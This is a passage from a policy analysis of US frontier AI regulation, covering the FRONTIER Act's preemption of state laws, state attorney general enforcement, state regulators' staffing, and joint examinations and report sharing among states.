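Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risks, third-party audits, and reporting incidents to governments. The audit clause covers any assessment of catastrophic-risk work "by a person other than its developer", so it would probably block inspections by a state's own employees as well as state requirements for private audits. States could still regulate people and businesses that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own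 purchases. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the sponsors wanted to match preemption to the functions the federal law would take over.

The bill doesn't define "new". If the word means duties created after the federal law, the Illinois audit requirement would survive. If it means duties that go beyond the federal ones, parts of the Illinois act might not survive. New York's registration rule could raise the same question, because the audit clause also mentions requirements to register. If New York lost that rule, it might also lose the fee that pays for its regulator.

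In return, a state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports, developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, and the results of audits and assessments. It isn't clear whether the results would include an IVO's full report. One clause lets attorneys general opt in to receive the assessment reports themselves, but another has developers send them redacted copies, and only federal officials could demand the unredacted version. A state attorney general who thought a redaction went too far could ask the department to review it within 30 days.

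An attorney general who had opted in could also sue for an injunction or a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The maximum for a 30-day violation would be $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The federal government would keep control of the litigation:

- The state normally has to notify the US attorney general before it files a case.
- If the US attorney general has already sued over the same violation, the state can't.
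- If the US attorney general sues later, the state's case stops. It can resume only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits.

These rules spare developers from fighting two cases about the same thing. However, a US attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could file a weak case and settle it on lenient terms, which would probably end the state's case too. States might also never be able to opt in, because they must do so under the department's regulations, and the bill says only that the department "may" write them.

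| | State agent | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Separate state law, as in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Congress and a federal regulator | Congress and the Commerce Department | The state |
| Who examines developers | State employees | Private auditors and licensed IVOs | Private auditors |
| Who can go to court | The federal government, perhaps with states as a backstop | The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | The state attorney general |
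| Who pays for the examination | All covered developers, through a fee | Each developer pays its own auditor | Each developer pays its own auditor |

### The dispute over preemption

The case for one national standard is fairly strong for catastrophic risks. A developer sells the same model in every state, and a cyberattack or an engineered disease wouldn't stop at a state border. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes broad preemption but said at a December 1 debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. That argument is weaker for audits, since the laws discussed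 here apply only to large developers.

CCIA has also estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast reported that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it provides very little evidence about the cost of a few extra audits.

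Opponents worry that if federal oversight turned out to be weak, states would have given up their power to respond. The bill's forerunner, a draft released in June, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption in court to challenge other state laws. Fiefia signed it and was still criticising the three-year limit in December. The July bill is narrower than the draft, but its preemption has no end date.

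States would also rely on other people's inspections. An attorney general could sue over a violation that a developer or an IVO had reported, but would have little chance of finding one that both had missed. The bill doesn't give states money to hire people who could read the reports critically. It suits a state with no AI law and no plans for one better than it suits Illinois or New York, because such a state would gain reports and a right to sue while giving up little.

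When Congress regulated earlier technologies, it tended to give both the states and the federal government responsibilities, either separate or overlapping, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie also found that the predicted chaos of conflicting state AI rules hadn't materialised, because most states had regulated particular uses of AI rather than developers. New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at developers, but those laws overlap more than they conflict. For example, a company that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline.

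ARI's plan would let a developer satisfy equivalent or weaker state requirements by complying with federal law, while leaving states free to demand more. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan moved towards ARI's position on state law on November 19, when she released a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption". State laws that protect the public better than the federal one would remain in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

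Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. The Illinois audit requirement would cover some companies that the federal bill would not, but the bill gives auditors better access and has larger penalties, so a court could reasonably call either one more protective. Congress could avoid the problem by comparing requirements one at a time or by naming the state laws that stay in force.

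The original bill, H.R. 9925, was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities probably make a federal floor more likely than a ceiling.

### New York, California and Illinois have few people for this work

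New York has gone furthest in building an AI regulator. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the RAISE Act. The office can write rules and sits within the Department of Financial Services, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. This placement is useful because the department already sends examiners into banks and insurers and charges those companies for its costs. It's unclear how many people DIGIT will employ.

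The state has also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, The Paypers reported. The $55 million would pay for about 18 specialists at $300,000 a year each for ten years if it all went on staff, but the centre will be able to afford fewer because it also needs buildings and computers. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to let the centre's researchers in for an audit.

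California's Government Operations Agency, which received no money for designating IVOs, mainly oversees departments that handle administrative work such as state technology, purchasing and personnel. Developers report serious safety incidents to a different body, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. California would have to decide which of the two should employ inspectors, or create a third body.

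The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security has the most relevant legal experience. It runs the state's radioactive materials programme under an agreement with the NRC, so it already licenses and inspects companies under federal review. But its inspectors know about radiation rather than AI, and none of the best-known developers has its headquarters in Illinois. The agency's fee on large developers could pay for a few AI specialists.

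All three states would compete for staff with CAISI, private evaluators and the developers. If ten states shared 30 specialists equally, each would have three, far fewer than the dozen that Stein and colleagues think a single threat could need. One or two large state teams that could lend staff to other states would be better.

### Most of the developers are in one state

Federal regulators use state pipeline inspectors in large part because pipelines run through nearly every state. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are less than an hour's drive away. A national system of state inspectors would therefore give most of its work to California, and if California declined to take part, the other states would have little to inspect.

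A federal agency could get most of the same benefit by opening an office in San Francisco, as the UK's AI Security Institute announced it would in 2024. This is probably the best argument against using state agents for AI, at least while there are only a few large developers. The case for them would be stronger if Congress kept CAISI's budget small, or if many more companies began training frontier models elsewhere.

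Data centres are a better fit for state inspectors because they are much more spread out. OpenAI uses a large one in Abilene, Texas, for example. A state inspector could check who can enter the building, whether the operator has secured the machines that hold model weights, and whether the hardware matches the company's records. These checks also require less knowledge of AI than an audit of a developer's safety work. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that data centres need a regulatory system similar to those for railways and electricity, and that states and the federal government would have to work it out together.

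Relying on California would also carry political risks. AI companies and their employees pay a lot of tax there, so a developer unhappy with its inspectors could threaten to move. California officials have been too close to a powerful local company before. In 2014, the utility PG&E disclosed emails in which its executives had lobbied officials at the state's utilities commission over which judge would hear a case about its gas rates. A state could also be too harsh, if an ambitious politician wanted a public fight with a big technology company. Having the federal regulator re-examine a sample of inspections would help with both problems.

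But a state could face pressure from Washington too. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without opposition but later died in the Senate. A state that relied on federal money for its inspectors would be easier to pressure, unless Congress set the conditions for payment in law.

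Security clearances are a smaller obstacle. A 2010 executive order set up a system for giving state and local officials access to classified information, usually up to the "secret" level. Clearances take time, though, and some work on nuclear or biological weapons requires a higher level, which is another reason to leave that work to federal staff.

Documents held by a state could be harder to keep confidential. The FRONTIER Act would exempt IVOs' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act when the Commerce Department holds them, but it doesn't mention state public records laws. Many of these laws protect trade secrets, but they may not protect a description of a weak safeguard. An agreement with a state could require its inspectors to keep their files on a federal system.

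### One examination for several governments

State agents could reduce the number of audits if other governments accepted their findings. Without coordination, a developer might need one audit for Illinois, another by an auditor licensed in New York if the second RAISE Act passed, and a third under federal law. Paying $1 million for each would hardly matter to OpenAI, but the same few auditors would have to ask the same questions three times.

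California, New York and Illinois already let developers meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes. An inspection by a state agent for the federal regulator could count toward those duties if the federal standard qualified.

Financial regulators have more practice at sharing examinations. Federal law requires regular on-site examinations of insured banks but lets the federal regulator accept a state's examination in place of its own in alternate periods. In 2020, state regulators announced that 78 large payments companies would each undergo one joint examination instead of a separate one by each state. One state leads a team from several states, and each state can use the result.

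California or New York could lead an examination of an AI developer, with specialists from other states and an observer from CAISI. Every regulator involved would receive the same report and decide for itself whether to act. State financial regulators have legal power to examine the companies they license, but none of the three states' frontier AI laws gives state employees a clear right to inspect a developer. A joint examination would therefore need the developer's consent until a state passed a law requiring access, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act might block such a law.

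Sharing reports would be easier. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) writes that states could securely exchange confidential reports on frontier AI safety through an existing platform for financial regulators. Narayan has in mind incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which began during internal testing, when other states would have had no public sign of a problem. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of a financial regulator.

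A shared platform would let a state without its own AI law learn from New York about a serious incident within days. Each state would still have to promise to keep the reports confidential, and the right officials might not have access, since Illinois, for example, has put its emergency management agency in charge of AI. More copies of the reports would also give hackers more chances to steal them. States could limit that risk by sending everyone a short alert and giving the full report only to officials who need it.
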